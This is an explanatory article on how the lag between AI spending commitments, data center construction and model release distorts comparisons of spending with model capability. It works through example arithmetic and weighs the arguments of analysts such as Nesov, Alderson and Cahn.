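# Time lags between AI investment, data center construction and the capability of released models

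## From a spending commitment to a released model, and what the delay does to comparisons

AI companies train their models on very large collections of specialised chips, which they pay for long before anyone can use the models. A company first commits the money, then waits for chips, buildings and electricity, trains a model, tests it and releases it. The whole sequence often takes one to three years.

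The delay between spending and release can distort the usual way of judging whether AI models improve as fast as spending on them grows, which is to compare this year's spending with this year's models. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, projected that spending on AI chips and data centers would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, but earlier and much smaller sums paid for most of what went into the models on sale that year. Ignoring the delay can make capability seem to fall behind spending, or run ahead of it, when nothing about the technology has changed.

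### The steps, and the date each one leaves behind

A capital commitment is a contract or public undertaking to spend, such as a lease on a planned building, an order for chips, or a project announced at a press conference. *Steel, Servers and Power*, a 2024 essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes the process for a leased data center. A property developer buys land and power, then offers a large technology company a lease of 15 or 20 years worth $2 billion to $10 billion in total. Once the lease is signed, the developer borrows against it. The lenders assess the tenant's credit and don't try to judge future demand for AI. Only then does the developer hire a general contractor, who hires subcontractors, who bring in workers and house them in hotels near the site. A technology company that builds its own data center acts as both tenant and developer.

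The date of a spending commitment appears in a press release and, if there is a contract, in a footnote to the company's accounts. On June 30, 2025, Microsoft had $92.7 billion of leases that had not yet begun, most of them for data centers, with start dates from its 2026 fiscal year to its 2031 fiscal year. One year later the figure was $329.1 billion. BTW Media pointed out that this sum was not current debt, that year's capital expenditure, cash already paid, or computing capacity that a customer could use. *Leases Not Yet Commenced*, by the newsletter writer Sean (2026), put the total of such leases for Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle at about $1.3 trillion. Orders for servers and electricity appear in a separate footnote. Sean (2026) found in *Purchase Commitments, Explained* that the big buyers do not all count the same things there, so the earliest date in the chain is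 also the hardest to compare across companies.

After the commitment, two jobs run at the same time. One is making the chips, nearly all of which pass through the factories of TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer. The public date for this job is the sale, which is reported in the quarterly revenue of Nvidia and the other chip designers. Epoch AI notes that chip sellers may book this revenue before the data center operator receives the chips, for instance when they sell to a server assembler.

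The other job is construction, which anyone with satellite photographs can follow. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centers, the photographs show when bulldozers clear the land, when roofs go on, and when building work stops. Local permits give more detail. A data center normally needs an air-quality permit because its diesel backup generators pollute, and the application gives the number and size of those generators, sometimes with blueprints attached. But a permit gives the date of a plan, which may later change. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. Among the sites in the database, the time from construction to operation ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

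During this stretch the money turns into capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips. Companies record capex roughly when equipment arrives or buildings are built, which may be long after they signed the contracts and somewhat before they pay. Microsoft (2026) reported $41 billion of capex for the quarter that ended in June 2026 and $35.8 billion of cash paid for property and equipment. About two thirds of the capex went on shorter-lived assets, mainly processors. Another $5.6 billion was finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases. At the end of that quarter Microsoft still owed suppliers $26.7 billion for property and equipment already on its books, up from $6.9 billion a year before, and it had committed a further $34.6 billion to construction not yet done.

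Capex forecasts can also change without any change in what companies build. In July 2026 Microsoft lengthened the assumed life of its data centers from 15 years to 25. This moved some future leases into a category that does not count as capex, its chief financial officer explained in remarks reported in PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*. Microsoft's plans stayed the same, but its capex forecast for calendar 2026 fell from roughly $190 billion to roughly $175 billion.

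A finished building can't run its chips until it has electricity, cooling, cabling and a network, and a delay in any of these can hold up the rest. In October 2025, Microsoft executive Amy Hood said the company had for some years been short of "the space or the power" for chips, and not really of chips themselves, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. *AI in 2026*, an outlook by Sequoia investor David Cahn, suggests checking for trouble at this step by watching whether the big buyers start storing new chips in warehouses.

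Outsiders date this step by equipment, taking rows of cooling units with fans, a line of generators and an electrical substation as signs that a building is close to ready. Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. It postpones the date if the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then. Companies sometimes report how long the last part takes, from the arrival of hardware to its first use. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, put it at about three months in May 2025 and at "within weeks" by the end of that year. Microsoft says it cut the time by nearly half in its largest regions over the year to June 2026.

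The result is a cluster, a group of chips networked so that they can work on one training run. Its operational date is the day from which those chips have power and are installed and usable. The time from the decision to acquire capacity until that day is the lead time. (Epoch AI's essay on the subject counts further, from the planning of a new model to its deployment, and by that measure Epoch AI puts lead times anywhere from roughly zero for a company that rents its chips to four or five years for one that needs a new chip factory.)

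A data center rarely becomes operational on a single day. By "operational", some companies mean the day a site first draws power, and others mean the day its computers first come online. Large sites also open building by building, over months or years. In a record dated March 24, 2026, Epoch AI noted that buildings 3 and 4 at the OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas looked complete but were not fully running. One clue was that fewer cars were parked beside them than beside buildings 1 and 2. Building 4 was due by then, according to a regulatory filing. A site can also be called operational long before it reaches its projected capacity, so an opening date should come with a capacity figure. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists a Nebraska site as already operational with computing capacity equal to 199,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and projects 904,000 for the third quarter of 2028.

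Once a cluster is running, a company can begin pretraining, which produces a base model from very large amounts of data. Pretraining is the step that uses the cluster as one machine, and for the biggest models it takes months. Companies seldom announce when a run began or ended, and Epoch AI says it has only limited data on training compute (the total number of operations that go into one model) for the leading closed models after early 2025. People infer the dates instead. In *What o3 Becomes by 2028*, Nesov (2024) reasoned that models trained on clusters of about 100,000 H100s must be close to release, because such clusters had existed for six months or more and no public model seemed to have come out of them.

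Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. The company also tests what the model can do and whether it is dangerous. It normally doesn't announce when these steps happen, and first discloses them in the documents published with the model on release day.

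The release date is the only date in the chain that is publicly known to the day, and benchmark scores follow soon after. Release can still depend on construction, because a company needs chips to run a model for customers as well as to train it, and a larger model needs more chips or newer ones. Nesov argued in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that OpenAI would probably keep the relatively small GPT-5 as its flagship until it and Microsoft had built enough of Nvidia's newer systems to serve something bigger, which he expected around mid to late 2026. If that is right, the release of a large model depends on a second round of construction, after the one needed to train it.

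### Flow and stock

Figures for AI inputs can measure flows or stocks, which are easy to confuse. A flow is what a company or industry adds in a period, such as the chips sold in a quarter or a year's capex. A stock is everything in place so far, including clusters, and a training run draws on that stock for as long as the run lasts.

The flow of new chips and the stock of installed chips can grow at very different rates. Imagine an industry that starts with no chips and installs 1 million in its first year, then 2 million, 4 million and 8 million. The flow doubles every year, while the stock goes from 1 million to 3, 7 and 15 million, so it triples at first and settles towards doubling. If the industry installs 8 million again in the fifth year, the flow stops growing, but the stock still rises 53%, to 23 million. Another flat year takes it to 31 million, up 35%. Far more chips are then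 available to train a model in the sixth year than in the fourth, even though annual investment has not risen. Epoch AI says that in the real industry, too, flat capex would still add to the stock of compute for years.

To add up chips of different generations, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI estimates that the world's chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The number running at that point depends on how long chips take to go from sale to use. If they take three months, the running stock was everything sold by the end of September, or about 16 million. If they take six months, it was about 12 million, which is 25% lower.

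Only part of the world's AI compute goes into new models. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) together had less than half of it at the end of 2025, and they use much of their share to serve customers and run experiments. A lab can therefore increase its training compute for a while by using a larger fraction of its total for training. Epoch AI thought this shift could keep training compute growing at 5× a year for another year or two even if the labs' total compute grew more slowly.

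### A fixed delay shifts levels and leaves growth alone

The effect of the delay on comparisons is simple enough to work out by hand. The growth rates and delays in the arithmetic that follows are all invented round numbers.

Let I(t) be the input that a company commits at time t, in dollars or chips or any other unit, and let L be the delay in years between committing it and having a model to show for it. The input behind a model released at time t is then I(t−L). Suppose input grows by a steady factor g each year. Going back L years means dividing by g that many times over, so

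I(t−L) = I(t) / g^L.

If input grows by a factor of g each year and the delay is L years, today's input is g^L times the input used for today's model. This ratio is constant because both inputs grow at the same rate. On a logarithmic chart they form parallel lines, with the line for released models L years to the right. With growth of 3× a year and a delay of 18 months, the ratio is 3^1.5, or about 5.2.

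Suppose the company now commits $100 billion a year, but the model it releases today came from commitments made at a rate of about $19 billion a year. Anyone who credits the model to the $100 billion will estimate AI's return per dollar at about a fifth of its true value. A same-date comparison, which sets the capability released in a period against the inputs of that period, can still show whether capability is growing as fast as it used to relative to spending. When growth is steady, the delay has little effect on that comparison of growth rates, so it doesn't need to be known. Comparing levels requires a matched-date comparison, which sets a model against the inputs that produced it.

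The size of the error depends heavily on L. If the input grows 3× a year, a one-year delay makes today's input 3 times what today's model used, a two-year delay makes it 9 times, and a three-year delay 27 times. L has no single value because it depends on which event is used to date the input. A lease may be signed three years before the model is released, while the cluster may start operating well under a year before. Capex combines spending from different stages. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. About $26 billion of that buys servers and networking, which arrive near the end of construction. The other $12 billion goes on land, building and utility works, much of it earlier. Some of the capex in a quarterly total may therefore be much closer in time to a finished model than the rest.

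### When growth changes, the comparison goes wrong

The effect of the delay is harder to work out when spending growth changes than when it is steady. Suppose company A has long doubled its spending each year and switches to quadrupling it, while the delay stays at 18 months. For the next 18 months, every model A releases comes from money it committed before the switch, when spending was still doubling each year. Over that time, A's spending grows by a factor of 4^1.5, or 8, while its usable input grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If company B instead slows from quadrupling its spending each year to doubling it, its spending grows about 2.8× over the same period and its usable input grows 8×. The table sets every quantity to 1 at the moment of the change.

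| Months after the change | A: spending | A: usable input | B: spending | B: usable input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 18 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 24 | 16 | 5.7 | 4 | 11.3 |
| 36 | 64 | 22.6 | 8 | 22.6 |

Both companies turn input into capability exactly as they did before. By month 36, usable input has risen 22.6× at each, though A has raised its spending 64-fold and B eightfold. An observer who compares A's spending with its models will say that capability is falling behind, and will probably say that AI has hit diminishing returns. The same observer will say that B's capability is growing faster than its spending, and may credit a clever discovery by its researchers.

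After the 18 months, A's usable input grows at 4× a year, the same rate as its spending, but the gap between their levels remains. Before the switch, A was spending 2.8 times what its latest model had used, and from month 18 on it spends 8 times as much. Anyone who expected A's models to reflect the faster spending growth from month 0 will keep finding them disappointing for as long as A keeps up the pace.

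This arithmetic can mislead when used to explain real figures, because it assumes that capability depends only on input, while in practice better training methods also raise it. If capability grows faster than spending, spending growth may have slowed a year or two ago, or the methods may have improved. These explanations look the same on a chart that compares spending and capability at the same date. Telling them apart requires dated records of the inputs, and few exist for the training steps.

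### When the delay itself lengthens

So far the delay L has been constant. If it instead grows by a quarter of a year every year, the delay at time t is L + 0.25t, and the usable input is I(t − L − 0.25t), which is I(0.75t − L). Models released a year apart then use inputs ordered only nine months apart. If orders grow at 4× a year, usable input grows at 4^0.75, or 2.8× a year.

Over four years, with a delay that starts at 18 months and ends at 30, orders rise 256-fold and usable input 64-fold. The missing factor of 4 is one year's growth, because the delay has gained one year. In general a delay that lengthens by k years per year turns growth of g into growth of g^(1−k). If the delay ever lengthened by a full year each year, usable input would stop growing altogether, whatever the company spent. A shortening delay does the reverse: lose a quarter of a year annually and 4× growth in orders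 arrives as 5.7×, which is why faster installation of the sort that CoreWeave and Microsoft describe can matter more than it sounds. (The result depends a little on bookkeeping. If each year's orders wait three months longer than the previous year's orders, counting by the date of the order, 4× becomes 3.0× instead of 2.8×.)

Company A's shortfall is an artefact of comparing the wrong dates, and it disappears once each model is compared with its own inputs. When the delay lengthens, however, model builders actually get less to work with each year than the growth in orders would suggest. Matching the dates explains that slowdown but doesn't remove it.

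### Three views of the delay

Observers disagree about how much of the actual record of model progress the delay explains. One view, from Martin Alderson's *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?* at the end of 2025, is that current models reflect computing power ordered well before the spending boom, so the boom's own results are still to come. A second view is that the delay explains little, because new methods and the people who find them determine how good a model is. As Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* puts it, "large-scale clusters alone are insufficient". A third view, from Epoch AI, is that the delay grows by about a year with every tenfold increase in compute, and that this will slow AI progress.

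## The view that today's models reflect computing power ordered years ago

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. For well over a year afterwards, other companies caught up with it, but no model seemed clearly better. In December 2024, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates AI companies' hardware from public clues, suggested that this was because nobody had yet released a model trained with much more computing power than GPT-4. Another possible explanation is that adding computing power had stopped helping.

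### The lull of 2024

GPT-4 probably took about 2e25 operations to train (a 2 followed by 25 zeros), on roughly 20,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, according to Nesov. The A100's successor, the H100, is about three times as fast, but until 2024 probably no training cluster had more than about 30,000 of them. An H100 performs about 1e15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a large training run achieves perhaps 40% of that. Over four months, or about 10 million seconds, 30,000 H100s could therefore perform a little over 1e26 operations, more than five times GPT-4's total.

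A fivefold increase is small compared with the increases between earlier GPT models. In a later post, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, Nesov equates a full step, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, with roughly 100 times more compute. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, a fivefold increase is about a third of such a step. The clusters needed for another full step did not exist in 2024.

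Rivals also could not match GPT-4 quickly just by spending money, because they needed a cluster of similar computing power and staff who knew how to train at that scale. Meta reached GPT-4's level with Llama 3 more than a year after GPT-4 came out. Training Llama 3 took 16,000 H100s and about 4e25 operations.

All these figures are outside estimates. OpenAI did not disclose how it trained GPT-4, and Nesov's numbers for it are based on rumors. The estimates have also changed over time. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) assumes that companies now train in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed, and that pretraining lasts three months. The table gives the 2026 estimates for the largest models of each year.

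| Models of | Assumed pretraining hardware | Operations | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20,000–25,000 A100s | 2.1e25 | 1 |
| 2024 | 32,000 H100s | 2e26 | 10 |
| 2025 | 100,000 H100s | 6e26 | 29 |
| 2026 | 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips | 1.3e27 | 62 |
| 2027 | 1 gigawatt of Nvidia's Blackwell chips or similar | 6e27 | 290 |

The revision makes the lull harder to explain by training hardware alone. Ten times GPT-4's compute is about half a step, which people should have noticed. Nesov's explanation is that by 2024 companies could train a considerably larger model than they could afford to run for their customers.

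### Chips designed before ChatGPT

A model generates text quickly and cheaply when it fits in the memory of a group of chips joined by fast links. An H100 server joins eight chips with a total of 640 gigabytes of memory. Nesov estimates that the ideal model for 2024's training compute had about 4.2 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Two H100 servers working in sequence could run a model with only about 1.3 trillion parameters at a useful speed. Companies therefore had to choose between a model much smaller than their training compute justified and one that was slow and expensive to run.

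Nvidia designed the H100 and the rest of its Hopper generation before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when few customers needed to run very large language models for millions of people. The next generation, Blackwell, comes in racks that join 72 chips and hold about 14 terabytes of memory, over 20 times as much as an H100 server. Nesov argued in 2025 that hardware reflecting the lesson of ChatGPT took two to three years to reach working data centers. Nvidia released the first of the Blackwell racks, the GB200 NVL72, in 2024, but Nesov expected gigawatt-scale installations of it only in 2026.

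This delay is easy to miss because it begins before a company orders its chips. Even if a company had bought H100s in early 2024 and had them running the next day, it would have been using chips designed for the market before ChatGPT.

The argument has some weak spots. Nvidia had a design that linked 256 Hopper chips, but almost everyone installed groups of eight. Nesov argues that few needed larger groups because big models were barely doing long chains of reasoning yet. That sounds right, but it means the industry lacked demand for such systems more than the knowledge to build them. Engineers can also partly work around small servers. The Chinese company DeepSeek spread its V3 model over at least 320 chips in 40 servers, although Nesov expects this method to cost more as models grow.

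Google doesn't fit this explanation easily. Nesov's *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026* (2025) notes that Google has long connected its own chips, called TPUs, in very large groups. If small servers had been the main thing holding models back in 2024, Google should have pulled ahead, but by Nesov's description everyone merely caught up that year. Google may have been held back by something else, since each TPU it used to train Gemini 2.5 was half as fast as an H100. Still, the chip-design delay is a less secure part of the case than the arithmetic on cluster size.

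### Alderson's sixfold wave

Nesov's account of 2024 concerns individual clusters. At the end of 2025, Alderson made a similar argument about the whole investment boom, starting from CoWoS, TSMC's process for packaging processors and memory together, which nearly all leading AI chips go through. Morgan Stanley had estimated how many silicon wafers of CoWoS capacity each chip designer would get. The total rose from 117,000 wafers in 2023 to 370,000 in 2024 and 670,000 in 2025, with 1 million expected in 2026. Nvidia had 60% of the 2026 allocation, and Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, had 15%.

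Alderson converted the wafers into computing power by guessing which chips each company would ship and how many fit on a wafer. Added together, the yearly figures gave a sixfold rise in installed capacity between 2024 and 2026. The total number of wafers, counted from 2023, would rise only about 4.4-fold. Most of the difference comes from the assumption that newer chips get more computing power out of each wafer.

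Getting a chip from TSMC into a working data center takes at least a month. GB200 systems took longer because they need liquid cooling, which reportedly leaked and let chips overheat. Alderson allowed at least six months from the day a chip is installed and powered to the end of training, and about 12 months for the whole process. A model released at the end of 2025 would then reflect the chips installed by the end of 2024.

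Alderson applied this to two new models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3. Opus 4.5 had particularly impressed him. METR, a research organization that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, had found that it succeeded more than half the time on software tasks that take a person over four hours. If Opus 4.5 came from 2024's hardware, critics who said 2025's enormous spending had produced disappointing models were judging it by models that earlier spending had paid for.

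The sixfold ratio in this calculation is useful, but the absolute totals are far too low. Alderson estimated world capacity at about 36 exaFLOP/s in 2024 and 220 in 2026 (one exaFLOP/s is 1e18 operations a second). Nesov estimates that OpenAI's Abilene site has about 800,000 Blackwell processors, each capable of 2.5e15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. Together they provide 2,000 exaFLOP/s, nine times Alderson's 2026 figure for the world. The 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025 provide about 20,000 exaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with Alderson's figure of just over 100.

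This error seems to multiply every year's total by roughly the same factor, so it mostly cancels out of the ratio between years. Alderson's totals imply that installed capacity grew about 2.8-fold in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled, and expected it to grow another two- to threefold in 2026. That would be a six- to ninefold rise over two years, so Alderson's figure is at the cautious end.

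With the 12-month delay, the added computing power would also reach users in stages. Models released at the end of 2026 would be built with the chips in place at the end of 2025, when capacity was about three times its 2024 level. The rest of the sixfold rise would reach users during 2027.

### One company's share of the world's chips

World computing capacity is a poor guide to how much a particular lab had. Epoch AI uses OpenAI's disclosures about the electrical capacity of the data centers it uses to estimate that the company had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says these figures probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

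OpenAI's computing power thus grew about fourfold a year while the world's stock tripled. Forecasts of its electrical capacity suggested another fourfold rise in 2026, which would make its growth from the end of 2024 about 17-fold. Alderson's sixfold wave is much too small for a company like that. In this case, the world figures understate the case for the view, since the gap between a lab's current capacity and the capacity behind its current models is wider than Alderson supposed.

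Evidence on how much computing went into a single model works against the view. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas in its largest run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If a GPU here means a full GB200 chip, 100,000 of them equal about 250,000 H100s, or 15% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A GB200 contains two processors, so if OpenAI counted each one as a GPU, the share is about 7%. OpenAI already had more than 250,000 H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2024, though probably not in one cluster. How many chips a lab can connect, and how many it can spare from serving customers, may therefore matter more to its next model than how many exist.

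A company can also gain computing capacity by renting chips that already exist. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data center, which had about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic's total at the end of 2025 had been perhaps a million or somewhat more. Such a transfer would not appear on a chart of world capacity because it leaves the total unchanged.

GPT-5.2 also casts doubt on the 12-month delay. OpenAI released the model on December 11, 2025 (*Introducing GPT-5.2*, 2025). Nvidia reports that OpenAI trained it on both Hopper chips and GB200 systems, and trained GPT-5.3-Codex, released two months later, entirely on GB200s. Wccftech quotes OpenAI as saying that GB200s were part of the training infrastructure for GPT-5.2. Cooling problems had delayed the arrival of GB200s, so at least some of the hardware behind GPT-5.2 had probably been running for well under a year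 when the model came out.

However, "trained" may refer only to the later stages of training. Nesov guesses that GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, still used the base model that OpenAI pretrained for GPT-4o in late 2023 or very early 2024. If so, its pretraining was almost two years old at release but its reinforcement learning was recent, so a single lag can't describe both stages.

Opus 4.5, Alderson's favorite example, fits the view better. Amazon announced Project Rainier, a huge cluster for Anthropic, in December 2024 in *AWS Trainium2 Instances Now Generally Available*. Less than a year later, Amazon declared it fully operational, with nearly 500,000 chips and over five times the compute that Anthropic had used for earlier models. But Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025, according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.5*. That was only weeks after the cluster was complete, so the finished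 cluster came too late to pretrain the model. Semafor's *AWS' massive multi-state AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* reported that most of the chips were serving customers in October, and that Anthropic used a portion of them for training in the evenings. Sections of the cluster that opened earlier may still have contributed, so "2024 hardware" is a reasonable guess about Opus 4.5, but only a guess.

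### What the view predicted for 2026

Nesov made specific forecasts, and some were wrong. In December 2024 he expected models trained on 100,000 H100s to be everywhere in 2025. A year later, in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, he judged that models of that size with fully up-to-date training had appeared only late in 2025, probably with Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had come out earlier but had not fully benefited from reinforcement learning, which Nesov thinks is partly why it looked underwhelming.

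The forecast for 2026 was also too early. Nesov expected 1-gigawatt training systems built in 2025 to begin producing models trained with about 5e27 operations in 2026. The revised estimate in the table is 1.3e27 operations for 2026, probably for Anthropic's Mythos 5, and models trained with about 5e27 do not arrive until 2027.

Public information about Astra fits the revised figure. Three months on 100,000 GB200 chips, at 40% of their 8-bit speed, comes to about 1.6e27 operations. The original forecast was about three times higher. Nesov seems to have been roughly right about how much capacity companies would have but wrong about how they would divide it. The 2024 forecast assumed that one training run would use a full gigawatt. The 2026 estimate assumes that a leading company had 1 to 2 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025 and used about 300 megawatts of it for pretraining.

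*Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026*, a forecast from June 2025, did better. It put the leading training system at 100,000 H100s in 2024, 100,000 GB200 chips in 2025, and at least 400,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. When Astra came out in September 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang mentioned plans to bring 400,000 online, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. So Astra, OpenAI's flagship of late 2026, was trained on a system of the size Nesov had listed for 2025. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the view, because the forecast was published more than a year before the model.

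The same post argued that only five companies (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta) could have leading training compute in 2026, because any other company would already have had to start building. No other company had joined them by September 2026, judging by the leading scores. Willison (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 both ranked above Astra on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The forecast was fairly safe, though, since the same five companies were ahead when Nesov made it.

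In late 2025 Nesov also predicted that Google and Anthropic would take the next step in scale in late 2026 or early 2027, since they would have enough hardware to run much bigger models, while OpenAI would only catch up with its rivals' models of late 2025. Anthropic moved sooner, announcing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* reports that Anthropic described the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not release it generally at the time, so it might not count under a strict reading of the forecast.

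OpenAI did much better than catch up to the level of late 2025. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, against 87.8% for Fable 5.1. It also reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can learn unfamiliar environments, against 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Astra's score on the Intelligence Index was lower than Fable 5.1's, at 61.2 to 65.7, which does suggest that OpenAI was behind. Nesov had allowed that OpenAI would have better methods by then, and these appear to have made up for much of its shortage of hardware.

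Alderson gave no numbers for 2026 but expected models to improve greatly once training on the newer chips was complete. They did improve greatly. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, OpenAI's score rose from 52.9% with GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to 95.0% with Astra nine months later. But someone who attributes progress to better training methods would have predicted the same improvement.

Comparing models from the same company is a little more informative. Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run, yet it scored almost the same on the Intelligence Index as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (60.9), so the bigger run evidently did not raise every score. On Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific work on a computer, Astra scored 64.6% and Sol 22.4%. OpenAI introduced new methods along with the extra chips, so the large gains cannot all be attributed to the hardware.

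A better test will come in 2027. If Alderson is right about the delay, models released that year would reflect the rest of the sixfold rise, and Nesov expects pretraining to grow more than fourfold that year. If those models improve no faster than the models of 2026 did, it will be much harder to argue that the spending's results are merely late.

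## The view that delay explains little of the record

By the fall of 2025, some people who followed AI spending had lost patience waiting for better models. David Cahn, a Sequoia investor who regularly compares data center spending with the revenue of AI companies, wrote in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that new model progress had "tapered off, despite much larger training clusters". If Cahn was right, delay could not explain the disappointing models, because the larger clusters had already arrived and had made little difference.

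Another argument reaches the same conclusion from almost the opposite claim, that models kept improving quickly even before new data centers were ready, because companies found better training methods and moved their existing computing power to more productive uses. The two arguments are unlikely to both be right about the same period.

### Cahn's case

Cahn argued that only artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, could justify plans for 100 or even 250 gigawatts of AI data centers. In Cahn's view, the probability of AGI implied by total data center spending was rising while the probability that scientists would give was falling. The researcher Ilya Sutskever had said in December 2024 that pretraining was dead, and the researcher Andrej Karpathy was forecasting "a decade of agents" rather than AGI in 2027. Cahn attributed the scientists'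 doubts to the limited supply of internet text, the difficulty of getting models to keep learning, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and which Cahn considered an incremental improvement.

GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 support Cahn's case better than GPT-5 does. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 after an unusually large training run, and many people found it disappointing. Epoch AI analyst Josh You says in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a Transformer article from later that year, that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. xAI gave Grok 4 more pretraining than any earlier model had received, but testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks xAI tried to "brute force their way to a result".

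Unlike those two, GPT-5 is not evidence of how much a larger training run improves a model, because OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. It also did better on tests than its reputation suggests. Epoch AI found dramatic improvements both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although it measured each with the benchmarks that mattered at the time.

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July 2026, Rob Wiblin recalls that Karpathy was still calling AI agents "slop" in October 2025. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, Karpathy described them as a "powerful alien tool". The main cause of the change was Claude Opus 4.5, which programmers could leave to work alone on a substantial project. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had solved continual learning or any of the other supposed obstacles. Companies had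 trained with more data and compute, and models had become reliable enough at each small step to complete a long series of them.

Progress probably did not slow in 2025. According to Epoch AI (2026), the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for other models. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. By this measure, there was no slump in 2025 that delay could explain, though the lull of 2024 may still need an explanation.

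In December 2025 Cahn predicted that 2026 would be a "Year of Delays", both for data centers and for AGI. Cahn estimated that the average AI data center takes about two years to build, so many of the projects announced in 2024 would be due in 2026, and expected a good number of them to be late. This prediction is hard to reconcile with the earlier essay, because the later the data centers are finished, the more reason there is to think that the spending on them has not yet had time to produce results.

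By July 2026, Cahn (2026) reported in *AI's $1.5T Question* that capital spending had sped up again, "driven by long-horizon agentic capabilities", and that AI coding had made it clearer how data centers could earn their money back. Cahn did not return to the claim about tapering. Cahn was still worried about the finances, and calculated that one year of spending at the current rate now needs $1.5 trillion of revenue from customers over its lifetime. The new explanation also complicates any comparison of spending with capability. If better models in late 2025 led companies to spend more in 2026, part of the link between the two runs from capability to spending, and adjusting for construction time will not correct for that.

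### When waiting stops being an answer

Cahn misjudged 2025, but not every appeal to delay is a good one. Rohan Pandey, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Transformer, wrote "Let the labs cook" in reply to people who declared pretraining finished before the biggest new data centers had produced anything. That is fair advice for a while, but it sets no time limit. Someone who expects great things from a data center can count the delay from when the site opens, then from when the last chips are running, and then from when post-training begins. They can dismiss any weak model released in the meantime as not the real one, so no result could ever refute their belief.

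The delay explanation is testable only if someone says beforehand which cluster matters, how large a training run it will support, when the model should appear and roughly how much better it should be. Two results would then count heavily against the explanation. One is a far larger training run that uses the best current methods throughout and still produces a model no better than those from smaller runs. The other is a sharp rise in capability before the new hardware is in use, since something else must then have caused it.

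GPT-4.5 came close to the first result. Nesov replies that it had not fully benefited from reinforcement learning. This reply is testable, though it sounds like an excuse that could rescue any theory, because a company can train a very large model and give it up-to-date post-training. Anthropic seems to have done this with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Wiblin reports that on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, Mythos delivered roughly six months of normal progress in three, after which the old pace resumed. Mythos is rumored to have about five times as many parameters as Anthropic's previous largest models, and Wiblin thinks the extra size alone may explain the jump. The evidence is only two data points and a rumor, so it can't settle much, but it goes against the idea that larger runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains.

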